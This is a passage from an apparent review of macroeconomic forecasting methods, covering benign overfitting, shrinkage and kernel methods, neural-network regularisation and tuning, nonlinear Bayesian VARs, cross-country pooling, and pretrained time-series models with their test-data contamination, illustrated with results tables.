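For benign overfitting, the number of time periods divided by the effective number of weak components should be close to zero. The lowest ratio Carriero and colleagues found in FRED-MD, with 798 months and 122 series, was 44. They got it by treating 25 components as strong, which left the equivalent of 18 equally weak components. The lowest ratio in the quarterly panel was about 39.

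The problem would remain even if the weak components were all equal. Removing six factors from 122 series leaves 116 components, about one for each month of a 120-month window. A longer history worsens the ratio of components to months. Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* that, with 120 months of data, a regression on the whole of FRED-MD is close to the peak in forecast error.

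Adding lags of the target does not help either. Liao and colleagues prove that, with T observations of one series and no intercept, a minimum-norm autoregression with p lags gives the same forecast as one with T − p lags. With 120 months of data, for example, 110 lags give the same forecast as 10. Each extra lag adds a coefficient but also removes one month from the estimation sample.

### Synthetic copies of the panel

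Carriero and colleagues widen the panel with synthetic data. They estimate a factor model, keep the part of each series that the factors explain, and replace the rest with random noise of the same variance. This produces a copy of the panel with the same months and factors but different noise. They place many such copies side by side, which multiplies the columns without adding months or information.

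They used these copies to trace double descent for consumer price inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment, training on 399 months and testing on the next 399. They started from an autoregression with one lag, then added the 122 principal components one at a time, followed by whole synthetic copies. For all four targets, the error rose sharply near 399 parameters and then fell. The real data supplied only 123 parameters, so both the peak and the second fall came from regressions that included synthetic columns. The quarterly panel, with about 240 series and 132 training quarters, has enough series to reach the threshold without copies, and its errors followed the same pattern.

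The copies work because their noise acts as a ridge penalty. Let $c_t$ be the part of month t's values that the factors explain. In a synthetic copy, the inner product of two different months is on average $c_t'c_s$, because their noise is independent. The inner product of a month with itself is on average $c_t'c_t+\lambda$, where λ is the sum of the specific variances of all the series. With enough copies, the matrix of inner products is proportional to K + λI, where K contains the products $c_t'c_s$. The same matrix appears in kernel ridge regression, so the minimum-norm forecast becomes a kernel ridge forecast with penalty λ. A forecaster can calculate it directly, without generating any copies.

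This kernel is linear, so the method is a regression on the usual factors with shrunken coefficients. Without the lagged target, each factor's coefficient is the ordinary one multiplied by

$$\frac{sT}{sT+u},$$

where s is the share of the panel's variance that the factor explains and u is the share that all the factors leave unexplained. With 120 months and McCracken and Ng's shares for FRED-MD (16% for the first factor, 52% unexplained), the first factor's coefficient shrinks by 3%, and that of a factor explaining only 2% shrinks by 18%. With 40 observations, the reductions are 8% and 39%.

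### How well the method forecast

Carriero and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary factor regression, using every available series in FRED-MD and its quarterly counterpart as a target. The forecasts run from 1969 to 2025, with rolling windows of 120 months or 40 quarters. The table gives the share of targets for which the new method had the lower error, and the share of those improvements that were significant at the 5% level.

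| Data and horizon | Targets with lower error | Significant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1 month | 92% | 34% |
| Monthly, 6 months | 99% | 54% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 99% | 50% |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 96% | 9% |
| Quarterly, 8 quarters | 96% | 30% |

The paper's claim that more than half of the wins at longer horizons are significant holds for the monthly data six months ahead, but not for the quarterly data. The gains are also small. Root mean squared error fell by about 1% on average in the monthly data and by 3% to 5% in the quarterly data. Wins on nearly every target are less impressive than they look, because all the targets share the same factors and historical episodes, so a slight improvement in the common method can improve almost every forecast.

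The comparison is fair in its treatment of dynamics. Both models use the same factors and one lag of the target. The benchmark estimates the lag's coefficient by ordinary least squares, and the new method estimates it by generalised least squares, which gives correlated observations different weights. This gives the new method no extra advantage, because a ridge regression that leaves the lag unpenalised produces exactly the generalised least squares formula.

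The difference between the kernel model and an ordinary factor regression is the shrinkage. Carriero and colleagues attribute the kernel model's gain to the weight it gives to past months with similar factor values, but an ordinary factor regression also forecasts with a weighted sum of past outcomes whose weights depend on the factor values. Shrinkage would explain why the quarterly gains are larger, since it is stronger in shorter windows. At the one-quarter horizon, the average gain was 0.7% in 1969–1989, 1.2% in 1989–2009 and 6.7% in 2009–2025. The last period includes the pandemic, when extreme factor values would have magnified any error in an unshrunken coefficient.

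The test did not include tuned ridge regression, the obvious competitor. In a related comparison, Liao and colleagues added columns of random noise to the predictors, computed the minimum-norm solution, and averaged the forecasts over 50 sets of noise. For monthly changes in US inflation, using 102 predictors and 120-month windows, they added about 420 noise columns. The mean squared error was 0.98, against 1.10 for tuned ridge regression and 1.12 for principal components. For economic growth across countries, the 60 predictors alone gave an error of 20.24, which shows how much the peak can increase error in real data. Adding noise columns reduced it to 0.94, compared with 1.19 for tuned ridge regression.

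Adding random noise columns acts on average like a ridge penalty equal to the number of columns, so its 11% advantage over ridge regression on inflation is surprisingly large. Liao and colleagues selected the number of noise columns on an earlier stretch of data but tuned the ridge penalty by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the sample in turn. In their simulations, adding noise lowered the error by only 0.4% to 3% relative to tuned ridge regression. Much of the difference for inflation may therefore come from the tuning. Fixing the ridge penalty at about 420 would be a simple way to check this.

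Carriero and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting succeeds when it implicitly builds a good kernel, and that extra parameters are not valuable in themselves. Their derivation supports this, since the best version of their method has no synthetic parameters. Their results are therefore evidence for shrinking linear factors, not for using nonlinear ones.

### The dispute over stock returns

This argument is more heated in finance. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They turned 15 predictors into up to 12,000 random features, which are sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the predictors. Regressions on these features produced a profitable strategy for timing the US stock market, even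 when each regression used only 12 months of data.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the profits without assuming that the model learned from the predictors. With so many random features, their inner products almost exactly equal a Gaussian kernel. The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Most of the predictors change slowly, so those are the most recent months. This makes the forecast a momentum strategy, which bets that recent returns will continue. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy bets less in turbulent times. Such a strategy happened to do well in the historical data.

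Nagel tested this explanation by altering the returns so that they tended to reverse. A method that learned from the data should have switched to trading on reversals, but the regression still produced a momentum strategy, which performed badly. In a second test, he removed most of the predictors' information about returns while preserving their persistence and volatility, and the strategy did nearly as well as it had with the original predictors.

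Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found double descent in the same setting, but the error fell only towards that of the historical average, as it did with the unrelated predictors in the first table. From 1931 to 2020, the minimum-norm forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of −0.01 relative to the historical average. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the regression with 12,000 features typically had only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, including the intercept. This is a measure of how many parameters the fit really uses. Guo and colleagues also paired the returns with predictors from other, randomly chosen periods, and about two-thirds of these scrambled versions had better risk-adjusted returns than the version with the correct dates.

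In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) defend and extend the original result. Nagel describes their exchange with another critic, Buncic, who found that larger models no longer did better once he averaged the forecasts over different random draws before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. This is a reasonable point about how to measure complexity, but it does not explain why the strategy kept betting on momentum when returns reversed.

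Liao and colleagues report results more favourable to large models. When they added noise columns to 15 ordinary predictors, their monthly return forecasts had an R² of 0.37%, compared with −1.59% for tuned ridge regression. But noise columns contain no nonlinear information, so this gain must also come from shrinkage.

### What carries over to autoencoders

As with the linear autoencoder, the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to accuracy. In linear regression, gradient descent starting from zero coefficients converges to the minimum-norm solution, so training can constrain a model even without an explicit penalty.

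The proofs do not apply to autoencoders because they cover regressions with fixed features and a unique solution, while an autoencoder learns its features and can reach different ones from different starting weights. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows how much the difference between fixed and learned features matters, even when the true relationship is linear. A model with fixed random features can only combine those features. With 100 inputs and 10 random weighted sums, the best combination captures on average a tenth of the squared length of the true weight vector. Training can move a neuron's weights towards the true ones, but with few data it can also fit them to noise.

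Minimum-norm regression fits the noise in the target and spreads it over many weak components. An overfitted autoencoder instead fits the noise in the panel, because its loss does not include the target. That noise reaches the forecast through the narrow layer, which has only a few neurons to spread it over.

The forecasting equation that follows usually has fewer coefficients than observations, as in Hauzenberger and colleagues' inflation test. It therefore falls before the peak, where each additional coefficient still increases the variance unless a penalty limits it.

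## Getting more from a short sample

A forecaster with 240 months of data can reduce the variance of a flexible model by constraining the whole model, limiting its nonlinear part to a few functions that many series share, or training it partly on data from elsewhere.

### Restraining a network

A weight penalty, also called weight decay, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss, as ridge regression does. Suppose a standardised predictor has a true coefficient of 0.1, the noise variance is 1 and there are 120 independent months. The least-squares estimate has a variance of 1/120, or 0.0083. Multiplying that estimate by 0.55 introduces bias but lowers the expected squared error to 0.0045. If the true coefficient is 0.3, the same multiplier raises the error to 0.021, two and a half times the least-squares error. A single penalty on all weights therefore reduces error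 when most effects are small and increases it when a few are large.

Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. It resembles a weight penalty because gradient descent learns the strongest patterns soonest. In a linear regression that starts from zero, k training steps bring the coefficient on a principal component with variance μ to the share

$$1-(1-\eta\mu)^k$$

of its least-squares value, where η is the learning rate. If ημ is 0.1 for a strong component and 0.005 for a weak one, twenty steps take the strong component's coefficient 88% of the way and the weak one's only 10%. This reduces variance, but a weak component that happens to predict the target stays almost unused. The forecast also depends more on the starting weights than it would after full training. The inflation autoencoder of Hauzenberger and colleagues, with at most 300 training steps, may have benefited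 from this kind of restraint.

Dropout sets a random share of the neurons or inputs to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely heavily on any one of them. In a linear regression, suppose each input survives with probability p and the survivors are scaled up by 1/p. On average, dropout then adds

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j b_j^2\sum_t x_{tj}^2$$

to the squared error, where $b_j$ is the coefficient on series j. For standardised series this is a ridge penalty of T(1−p)/p. With 120 months, dropping half the inputs gives a penalty of 120, and dropping a tenth gives 13. The penalty spreads weight over correlated series, which suits a panel full of near-duplicates. But dropout makes training noisier and slower, and it is risky in an autoencoder's narrow layer, where losing two of five factors removes much of what the decoder needs.

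Averaging forecasts from networks with different random starts reduces only the variance that the starts cause. If the sample and the random start each contribute a variance of 0.05, the forecast from one network has a variance of 0.10 and the average of ten has 0.055. Adding more networks cannot bring the variance below 0.05, because they are all trained on the same months. Averaging adds no bias and takes only more computing time. With autoencoders, the forecaster has to average the forecasts rather than the factors, because a factor from one run may have no counterpart in another.

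Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, combined weight decay with averaging in a small network that had one hidden layer and used only the latest twelve values of the series it forecast. Across 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019, its median root mean squared error relative to a one-lag autoregression was 0.99 one month ahead and 1.00 twelve months ahead. With these restraints, the network was about as accurate as the autoregression for a typical series, but its worst relative error one month ahead was 1.91, compared with 1.10 for a linear factor model.

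A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over sets of weights instead of a single set. The forecaster starts from a prior, for example that every weight is normally distributed around zero with variance τ², and updates it with the data. If the noise variance is σ², the most probable set of weights is the one that a weight penalty of σ²/τ² would select. The Bayesian forecast instead averages the forecasts from many sets, counting those that fit well more heavily. Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish the randomness of the observations from our lack of knowledge about the process behind them. More data reduce only the lack of knowledge, which is large in a short sample, so the forecast distribution should be wide. The method needs heavy computation, and its prior is hard to judge because few economists have an opinion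 about a single weight in a network.

### Tuning on months that come later

Forecasters usually choose the penalty, the dropout rate and the number of training steps by comparing errors on a validation block, a run of months left out of the fitting. This block has to follow the training months. Most validation months picked at random would have neighbours in the training data, and neighbouring observations of twelve-month growth overlap, so a network that memorised its training data would appear to forecast well. Leaving out one month at a time, as Exterkate and colleagues did, has the same weakness at long horizons and tends to select too little regularisation.

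Holding out data makes a model's estimates less precise, especially when the series are short. Suppose a forecaster has 240 months of data, forecasts twelve months ahead and wants 60 validation forecasts. The full window provides 228 pairs of predictors and outcomes, but only 157 of the outcomes have occurred by the date of the earliest validation forecast, so the model can train only on those pairs. For a given number of coefficients, this raises the estimation variance by about 45%.

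Refitting on all 228 pairs after validation recovers most of what is lost by holding out data, although settings chosen for the smaller sample will be slightly too restrictive. Early stopping is harder to carry over to the full sample because no held-out months remain to show when to stop. Fen and Undavia put their recurrent network at a disadvantage by training it without the twenty validation quarters that all their other models used, and by training it only once while re-estimating the linear models as new data arrived.

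With a short validation block, the choice of settings also depends largely on luck. Suppose forecast errors have a variance of 1, and the forecasts from two settings typically differ by 0.25. The monthly difference between their squared errors then has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If months are independent and one setting's true mean squared error is 0.05 lower, the chance of choosing the wrong setting is as follows.

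| Validation months | Chance of choosing the worse setting |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 60 | 22% |
| 240 | 6% |

Kutateladze's five observations thus did little better than a coin toss at this kind of choice. Serial correlation makes the odds worse still.

When many settings are tried, the lowest validation error tends to understate that setting's true error. If twenty settings are equally good, and their validation errors scatter independently around the true value with a standard error of 0.05, the lowest will be about 0.09 too low on average. Measuring the chosen setting's forecasting accuracy therefore requires a third block of later data.

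One remedy is to repeat the training and validation from several dates, for instance by training on 120 months and validating on the next twelve, then training on 132 and validating on the twelve after that. The validation months then cover more of the business cycle, but the earliest rounds tune the model for a much shorter sample than the final one.

Some Bayesian models avoid the split altogether. The marginal likelihood, the probability that a model with given settings assigns to the whole sample, can be written as

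$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each term of the marginal likelihood scores a forecast of month t from earlier months only, so every month serves for both fitting and validation. Carriero and colleagues used the marginal likelihood to tune a Bayesian vector autoregression, whose prior pulls each equation towards a simple univariate model. With 120 series and six lags, each equation has 721 coefficients, but only a handful of settings control the prior. However, the marginal likelihood measures accuracy one month ahead, even if the forecaster cares about next year, and it rarely has a closed form for neural networks.

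Any selection procedure should include a linear model among the candidates. Chi and colleagues included a linear activation function among the settings they tuned, and they found that shrinkage mattered far more than nonlinearity.

### A few nonlinear functions shared by many series

Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, keep an ordinary linear vector autoregression and add a small nonlinear part:

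$$y_t=Ax_t+\Lambda\mu(x_t)+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $y_t$ contains 22 quarterly series, and $x_t$ contains their values in the previous two quarters, which makes 44 inputs. $\mu(x_t)$ contains between one and eight unknown functions of those inputs, and the loadings in Λ determine how much each series responds to each function. If output, consumption and employment all fall faster as credit tightens, the model can use one function for all three instead of estimating a separate one for each.

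Each function is the sum of 250 regression trees. A tree divides the quarters by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a credit spread exceeded some threshold, and assigns one value to each group. This is the cell method, except that the data determine the boundaries. One prior keeps every tree small. Another pulls the loadings towards zero, more strongly for each additional function, so the model can become almost linear. Beyond the range of past data the trees give constant values, so only the linear part extrapolates.

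Fitting one function to several series helps because each quarter then provides several observations of it, but common shocks limit the benefit. If ten series follow the same curve, averaging them cuts the noise variance to 10% of its original level when their errors are independent, but only to 55% when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Ten series covering the same period also contain no more recessions than one.

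In simulations with 16 series and 250 periods, the model's one-step-ahead joint log predictive likelihood was 4.9 to 6.1 higher than a linear model's when the data were nonlinear. When the data were linear, the two models did about equally well. However, the functions were easier to find than they would be in practice, because the simulated series shared two common shocks and had almost no noise of their own.

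The forecasting test covers 2002 to 2023, with an initial estimation sample of only 102 quarters. It uses the energy score, which measures the accuracy of a probability forecast for all 22 series together. The score is the average distance between simulated outcomes and the actual one, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated outcomes. Lower scores are better, and the table gives them relative to the same model without the nonlinear functions.

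| Quarters ahead | One shared function | Eight shared functions | One function per series | Gaussian process | Drifting coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The gains of 9% to 13% at horizons of a year or more are good evidence that a small nonlinear addition can improve forecasts from quarterly data. A single function produced nearly all of these gains. Sharing functions across series saved computing time more than it improved accuracy. A model with a separate function for every series did almost as well but took about 30 minutes to estimate instead of nine. Drifting coefficients produced most of the gain in the smaller models of Luo and colleagues but did badly in this larger one.

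The improvement was largest in 2008–2019, when the model's score for forecasts one year ahead was 13% to 14% lower. In 2020–2023, its forecasts one quarter ahead were no more accurate than the linear model's.

The reason the model forecasts better is less clear. Forecasts of the federal funds rate improved the most, by more than 30% in 2008–2019, yet the rate's loadings on the nonlinear functions were close to zero. Its estimated nonlinear component varied less than a tenth as much as its linear one. Nonlinear effects on other series may have affected interest rates over several quarters, or including the functions may have changed the estimated linear coefficients and forecast ranges. The published comparison cannot separate these explanations.

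*A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* estimates a separate function for each of 105 quarterly series, whereas Clark and colleagues estimate a few functions of many inputs. The inputs here are only two, four or eight factors, which follow a linear vector autoregression. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the function's values at any set of points are jointly normal, with correlations given by a kernel. Nearby factor values therefore imply similar outcomes.

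This becomes more demanding as the number of factors grows. The paper approximates each curve with sine waves. Combining eight waves for each of two factors gives 64 terms, but combining even four waves for each of eight factors would give 65,536. The additive version fits a separate curve for each factor, so it needs only 64 terms for eight factors.

The test used forecasts of output, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from 1992 to 2023. The best model had only two factors, while the linear benchmark had four. Both allowed the size of shocks to vary. The best model's largest gain in the joint energy score, nearly 14%, came one quarter ahead and shrank to about 9% when the test ended in 2019. The gain two years ahead was about 6% with or without the pandemic. Forecasts of the federal funds rate improved most, by almost 14% one quarter ahead. A curve that flattens near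 zero helps with a series that spent years there. Employment forecasts did not improve one quarter ahead.

Part of the short-horizon advantage may come from using fewer factors. In the test that ended in 2007, the two-factor nonlinear model beat the four-factor benchmark by 1% one quarter ahead, but a two-factor linear model beat it by 4%. Two years ahead, the nonlinear model beat the benchmark by 5% and the two-factor linear model beat it by 2%, which is clearer evidence that nonlinearity helps.

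The Gaussian process column in the table above is also indirect evidence about very wide Bayesian neural networks, because a one-hidden-layer network with suitable independent priors on its weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of neurons grows without limit. The gain was about 5% at horizons of a year or more, and there was none at one quarter. The match is loose because the kernel that a particular network implies may differ from the one tested. *Macroeconomic forecasting and sovereign risk assessment using deep learning techniques* (2023) compares narrower Bayesian networks with Bayesian model averaging on macroeconomic series. One version of the network uses ReLU. In another, neurons compete in small groups and only the winner passes on its output, which restrains the network further.

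### Borrowing data from other countries

Pooling countries adds observations without waiting for time to pass, but introduces bias if their economies work differently. Suppose a coefficient varies across countries with variance τ², and an estimate from one country's data has variance v. The average of K countries' estimates misses a given country's coefficient by an expected squared error of

$$\tau^2\left(1-\frac1K\right)+\frac{v}{K}.$$

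Pooling data across countries reduces the expected squared error of a country's estimated coefficient when τ², the variance of the true coefficient across countries, is smaller than v, the sampling variance of an estimate from that country's data alone. With 200 independent quarters, a standardised predictor and a noise variance of 1, v is 0.005, so pooling helps if the coefficient's standard deviation across countries is below 0.07. Serial correlation or a larger model raises v and makes pooling more attractive.

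Fen and Undavia tested how similar countries are by leaving the target country out of the training data. For a linear model with four lags of three variables, the average error one quarter ahead was 7.90 when each country used only its own history, 4.72 with all 50 countries, and 4.70 with every country except the one being forecast. For a two-lag autoregression, which had less room to overfit, the errors were 5.22, 4.88 and 5.07. For the United States, linear models that used only foreign data achieved about 79% of the improvement from pooling. Adding GDP per head to let the neural network adjust to richer and poorer countries did not help.

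The best pooled method came close to the accuracy of professional forecasters. Its error for US GDP one quarter ahead was 1.97, against 1.86 for the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Five quarters ahead, its error was 2.61, against 2.65 for the survey median. The models had an advantage because they used data as revised by 2020, while the forecasters had only the figures available at the time.

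Extending this approach to autoencoders would require roughly the same series for every country. Fen and Undavia pooled only three variables, so they gained countries but gave up the wide panel that factor methods depend on.

### Models pretrained on unrelated series

Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, take pooling much further. Developers train one large network on thousands of series, including electricity demand, traffic and sales, to predict later values from earlier ones. An economist can then give the trained model the 240 months of US employment data as input and get a forecast without estimating anything, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Salesforce, for example, trained its Moirai model on more than 27 billion observations.

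Most of these models are transformers, the type of network behind language models. They compare each stretch of a series with the others and weight them by relevance, somewhat like a kernel whose measure of similarity comes from training on other series.

*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) recommends comparing a pretrained model with a univariate autoregression and a Bayesian vector autoregression when the history is short and the number of variables is modest. Carriero and colleagues made this comparison in the study, updated in August 2026, that also included the small neural network. The table shows the median root mean squared error over 120 series and the error for the worst single series, both relative to a one-lag autoregression, for 1985–2019.

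| Method | Median, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Worst, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Linear factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| Chronos (Amazon) | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Moirai, large version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| TimesFM (Google) | 1.014 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.482 |

These were the three best of six families of pretrained models. Chronos was slightly more accurate than the linear methods for the median series, while the other two were about as accurate or worse and made more large errors. A fourth model, Lag-Llama, had an error more than seven times the benchmark's for one series.

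Carriero and colleagues then used the pretrained models to forecast only the errors of the Bayesian vector autoregression. With TimesFM, this combination had a median relative error of 0.980 one month ahead and a worst case of 1.150. Both figures are close to those of the vector autoregression alone, so TimesFM added little at this horizon. Three months ahead, the combination had a median of 0.956, better than either model alone.

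Related series help these models, as they help factor models. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the successor to Chronos forecast consumer prices about as well as standard statistical methods when it received one series at a time. When it also received related price series, it beat the strongest of those methods in most comparisons at both the three-month and twelve-month horizons.

### When the test data are in the training data

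A pretrained model may already have learned from the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. The documented training data for three of the models that Carriero and colleagues tested, including Moirai, contain many of the same FRED series. A forecast for 2009 from such a model is not out of sample, even if the economist supplies data only up to 2008. This makes the 1985–2019 results less favourable to pretraining than they look, because most of the models only matched linear methods despite this possible advantage.

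Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, call this temporal contamination and distinguish it from revision bias, which arises when a model learns from revised figures instead of first releases. The average absolute revision to annualized US GDP growth exceeds one percentage point. Removing the target series from the training data would not fully eliminate temporal contamination, because sales or electricity data from 2008 and 2009 also show a sudden collapse and when it happened.

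The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, faced this difficulty with *BISTRO* (2026), a version of Moirai further trained on macroeconomic data. BISTRO forecast the persistence of the 2021 inflation surge much better than an autoregression, but its training data included that period. The article argues that a model which had memorised the series would have reproduced the surge perfectly. However, an imperfect forecast does not rule out partial memorisation, which could also have improved the forecast.

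A separate test on four periods excluded from training (1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24) is more convincing. BISTRO forecast US inflation better than the autoregression at every horizon except one month, but made large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24. Even in this test, the model that forecast 1995 had been trained on data from later decades.

The simplest safeguard is to test on months after the training data end. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) forecast 101 FRED-MD series for January 2025 to June 2026 from the preceding 240 months. It measured absolute errors relative to those of a naive forecast over the training months. From November 2025 onwards, automatically selected ARIMA models, a standard linear family for single series, had the lowest average relative error, at 0.722. TimesFM-3, a newer version of Google's model, averaged 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks.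 A few series raised its average because it extended recent movements too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. All the forecasts started from December 2024, so the result covers only one episode and does not establish a general ranking.

MACROCAST avoids contamination by using simulated data. Carriero and colleagues first trained a network with one million parameters on about ten million artificial series containing trends, cycles, sudden breaks and spikes. For each forecast date, they then estimated factor models, Bayesian vector autoregressions and univariate autoregressions on the data published by that time. They simulated panels from these models, created more by rearranging blocks of the actual history, and trained the network further on both sets of panels. Each round of training took nine minutes.

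They tested it on forecasts from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out those for the first half of 2020. The next table again gives root mean squared errors relative to a one-lag autoregression.

| Method | Median of 123 series, 1 month | Median, 3 months | Median, 12 months | Employment, 1 month | Federal funds rate, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 | 0.855 | 1.557 |
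| Linear factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 | 0.873 | 1.576 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.874 |
| Moirai 2, small version | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.807 | 0.896 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.747 | 0.863 |

The typical gain is small, at 3% one month ahead and almost nothing a year ahead, but it is widespread. MACROCAST beat the autoregression for 86% of series at one month and about 75% at twelve. For the Bayesian vector autoregression, the share fell from 53% to 17%. The differences were larger for employment and the federal funds rate, and both linear panel methods did much worse than the autoregression on the funds rate.

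Training used no future data, but hindsight may have influenced the design. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the data transformations and the list of excluded series were based on the full revised sample. The developers of the artificial series also knew that economic data contain breaks and outliers.

### Whether pretraining removes the need for data

Pretraining uses a large sample of other series to teach a network how series tend to behave, such as how long a disturbance lasts, when a trend flattens, and how much of a jump to ignore. An economist then needs only enough history to indicate which of these patterns applies. A model estimated from scratch has to learn the patterns themselves from the same 240 months.

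Links between particular economic variables do not transfer so easily. In one exercise, *BISTRO* compares inflation forecasts under different oil price paths. The original Moirai gave the same forecast for every path. The forecasts from the version trained on macroeconomic data responded to the oil price, and more than proportionally to larger increases. That version had to learn the response from economic data, which make up only a small fraction of the general training collections.

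Further training of a pretrained model on a short macroeconomic sample is still limited by the lack of data. Carriero and colleagues cite a study by Guerrón-Quintana and co-authors in which such training made Chronos-2 less accurate for most variables and horizons, apparently because it overfitted. Simulation can provide more training data, but those data depend on the assumptions used to generate them. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) estimate a theoretical model of the economy on an early part of the data, then use it to generate millions of artificial panels to train a transformer. The transformer can learn the theory's implications very precisely, but more artificial panels cannot correct errors in the theory.

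The same limit applies to nonlinearity in MACROCAST. The factor models and autoregressions that generate its training panels are all linear. The rearranged blocks repeat recessions already in the sample, so, like the synthetic copies of FRED-MD, they add no evidence on how the economy behaves in a crisis. MACROCAST may forecast better than the models that generated its training data because it combines them, relying on whichever suits a series' recent history. If so, it would be a good forecasting tool for short samples, but its accuracy would not show that the US economy is nonlinear.

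## How much of the gain comes from nonlinearity

A nonlinear method that beats linear factors usually differs from them in other ways too. It may have a stronger penalty, more careful tuning or bounded forecasts. To measure what nonlinearity contributes, a study has to keep everything else the same.

Early comparisons found little advantage in using neural networks. Swanson and White (1997) compared them with linear models for US macroeconomic series, and Stock and Watson (1999) compared linear and nonlinear forecasts based only on each series' own past. Chi and colleagues review this literature and conclude that nonlinearity brought limited improvements in those years. Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005) also found no consistent gain from neural networks. Nonlinear models of that period often fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a typical sign of overfitting. Newer methods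 constrain flexible functions much better, so we can't assume the early results apply to them.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux, Stevanovic and Surprenant separate four features of machine learning and run 46 models that combine them in different ways. They forecast US industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the term spread (the gap between ten-year and overnight interest rates) 1 to 24 months ahead. The test months run from 1980 to 2017, and the training sample starts in 1960 and grows over time.

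For each forecast, the study calculates an R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the target's variance. It then compares models that differ in one feature:

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=\alpha_f+\phi_{t,v,h}+u_{t,h,v,m}.$$

Here m is the model, v the target, h the horizon and t the month. The term $\phi_{t,v,h}$ is a separate constant for each combination of month, target and horizon, so a model doesn't score better just because a month was easy to forecast. The coefficient $\alpha_f$ is the average change in R² from adding feature f.

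| Feature | Standard choice | Alternative | Effect on R², in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Linear equation | Kernel ridge regression or random forest | Positive in most cases, up to 23 |
| Regularisation | Linear factors | Ridge, lasso or a mixture of both | No gain on average, losses of up to 20 |
| Validation | BIC | Five-fold cross-validation | About 0 |
| Validation | BIC | Errors on the last quarter of the sample | −1.4 |
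| Loss | Squared errors | A loss that ignores small errors and grows in proportion to large ones | Usually negative |

A random forest averages hundreds of regression trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The largest losses came from sparse models, such as those fitted with the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

The nonlinearity is in the forecasting equation. Models that use the panel first compress it with ordinary PCA, then apply a kernel or a forest to the factors and to lags of the target. Other models use only lags of the target. The next table gives root mean squared errors relative to an autoregression, with five-fold cross-validation throughout.

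| Target and horizon | Own past, linear ridge | Own past, kernel ridge | Factors, linear ridge | Factors, kernel ridge | Factors, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.943 | 0.971 | 0.953 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.001 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Industrial production, 24 months | 1.027 | 0.959 | 0.921 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
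| Unemployment, 1 month | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 0.989 | 0.869 | 0.931 | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| Unemployment, 24 months | 0.999 | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.795 | 0.785 |

Replacing the linear ridge regression on factors with a kernel ridge regression lowered the twelve-month-ahead forecast error by 12% for unemployment and 8% for industrial production. One month ahead, the change made no difference for unemployment and raised the error for industrial production. For the term spread, the kernel regression's one-month-ahead error was more than a third larger than the autoregression's.

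Much of the gain can be had without a panel. A kernel regression on only the target's own past lowered the twelve-month error by 12% for unemployment and 9% for industrial production. For production, the kernel forecast without factors was as accurate as the one with them. For inflation 3, 9 and 12 months ahead, the best model was again a kernel regression on inflation's own past. These gains cannot come from nonlinear links between many series, which kernel PCA and autoencoders are meant to capture.

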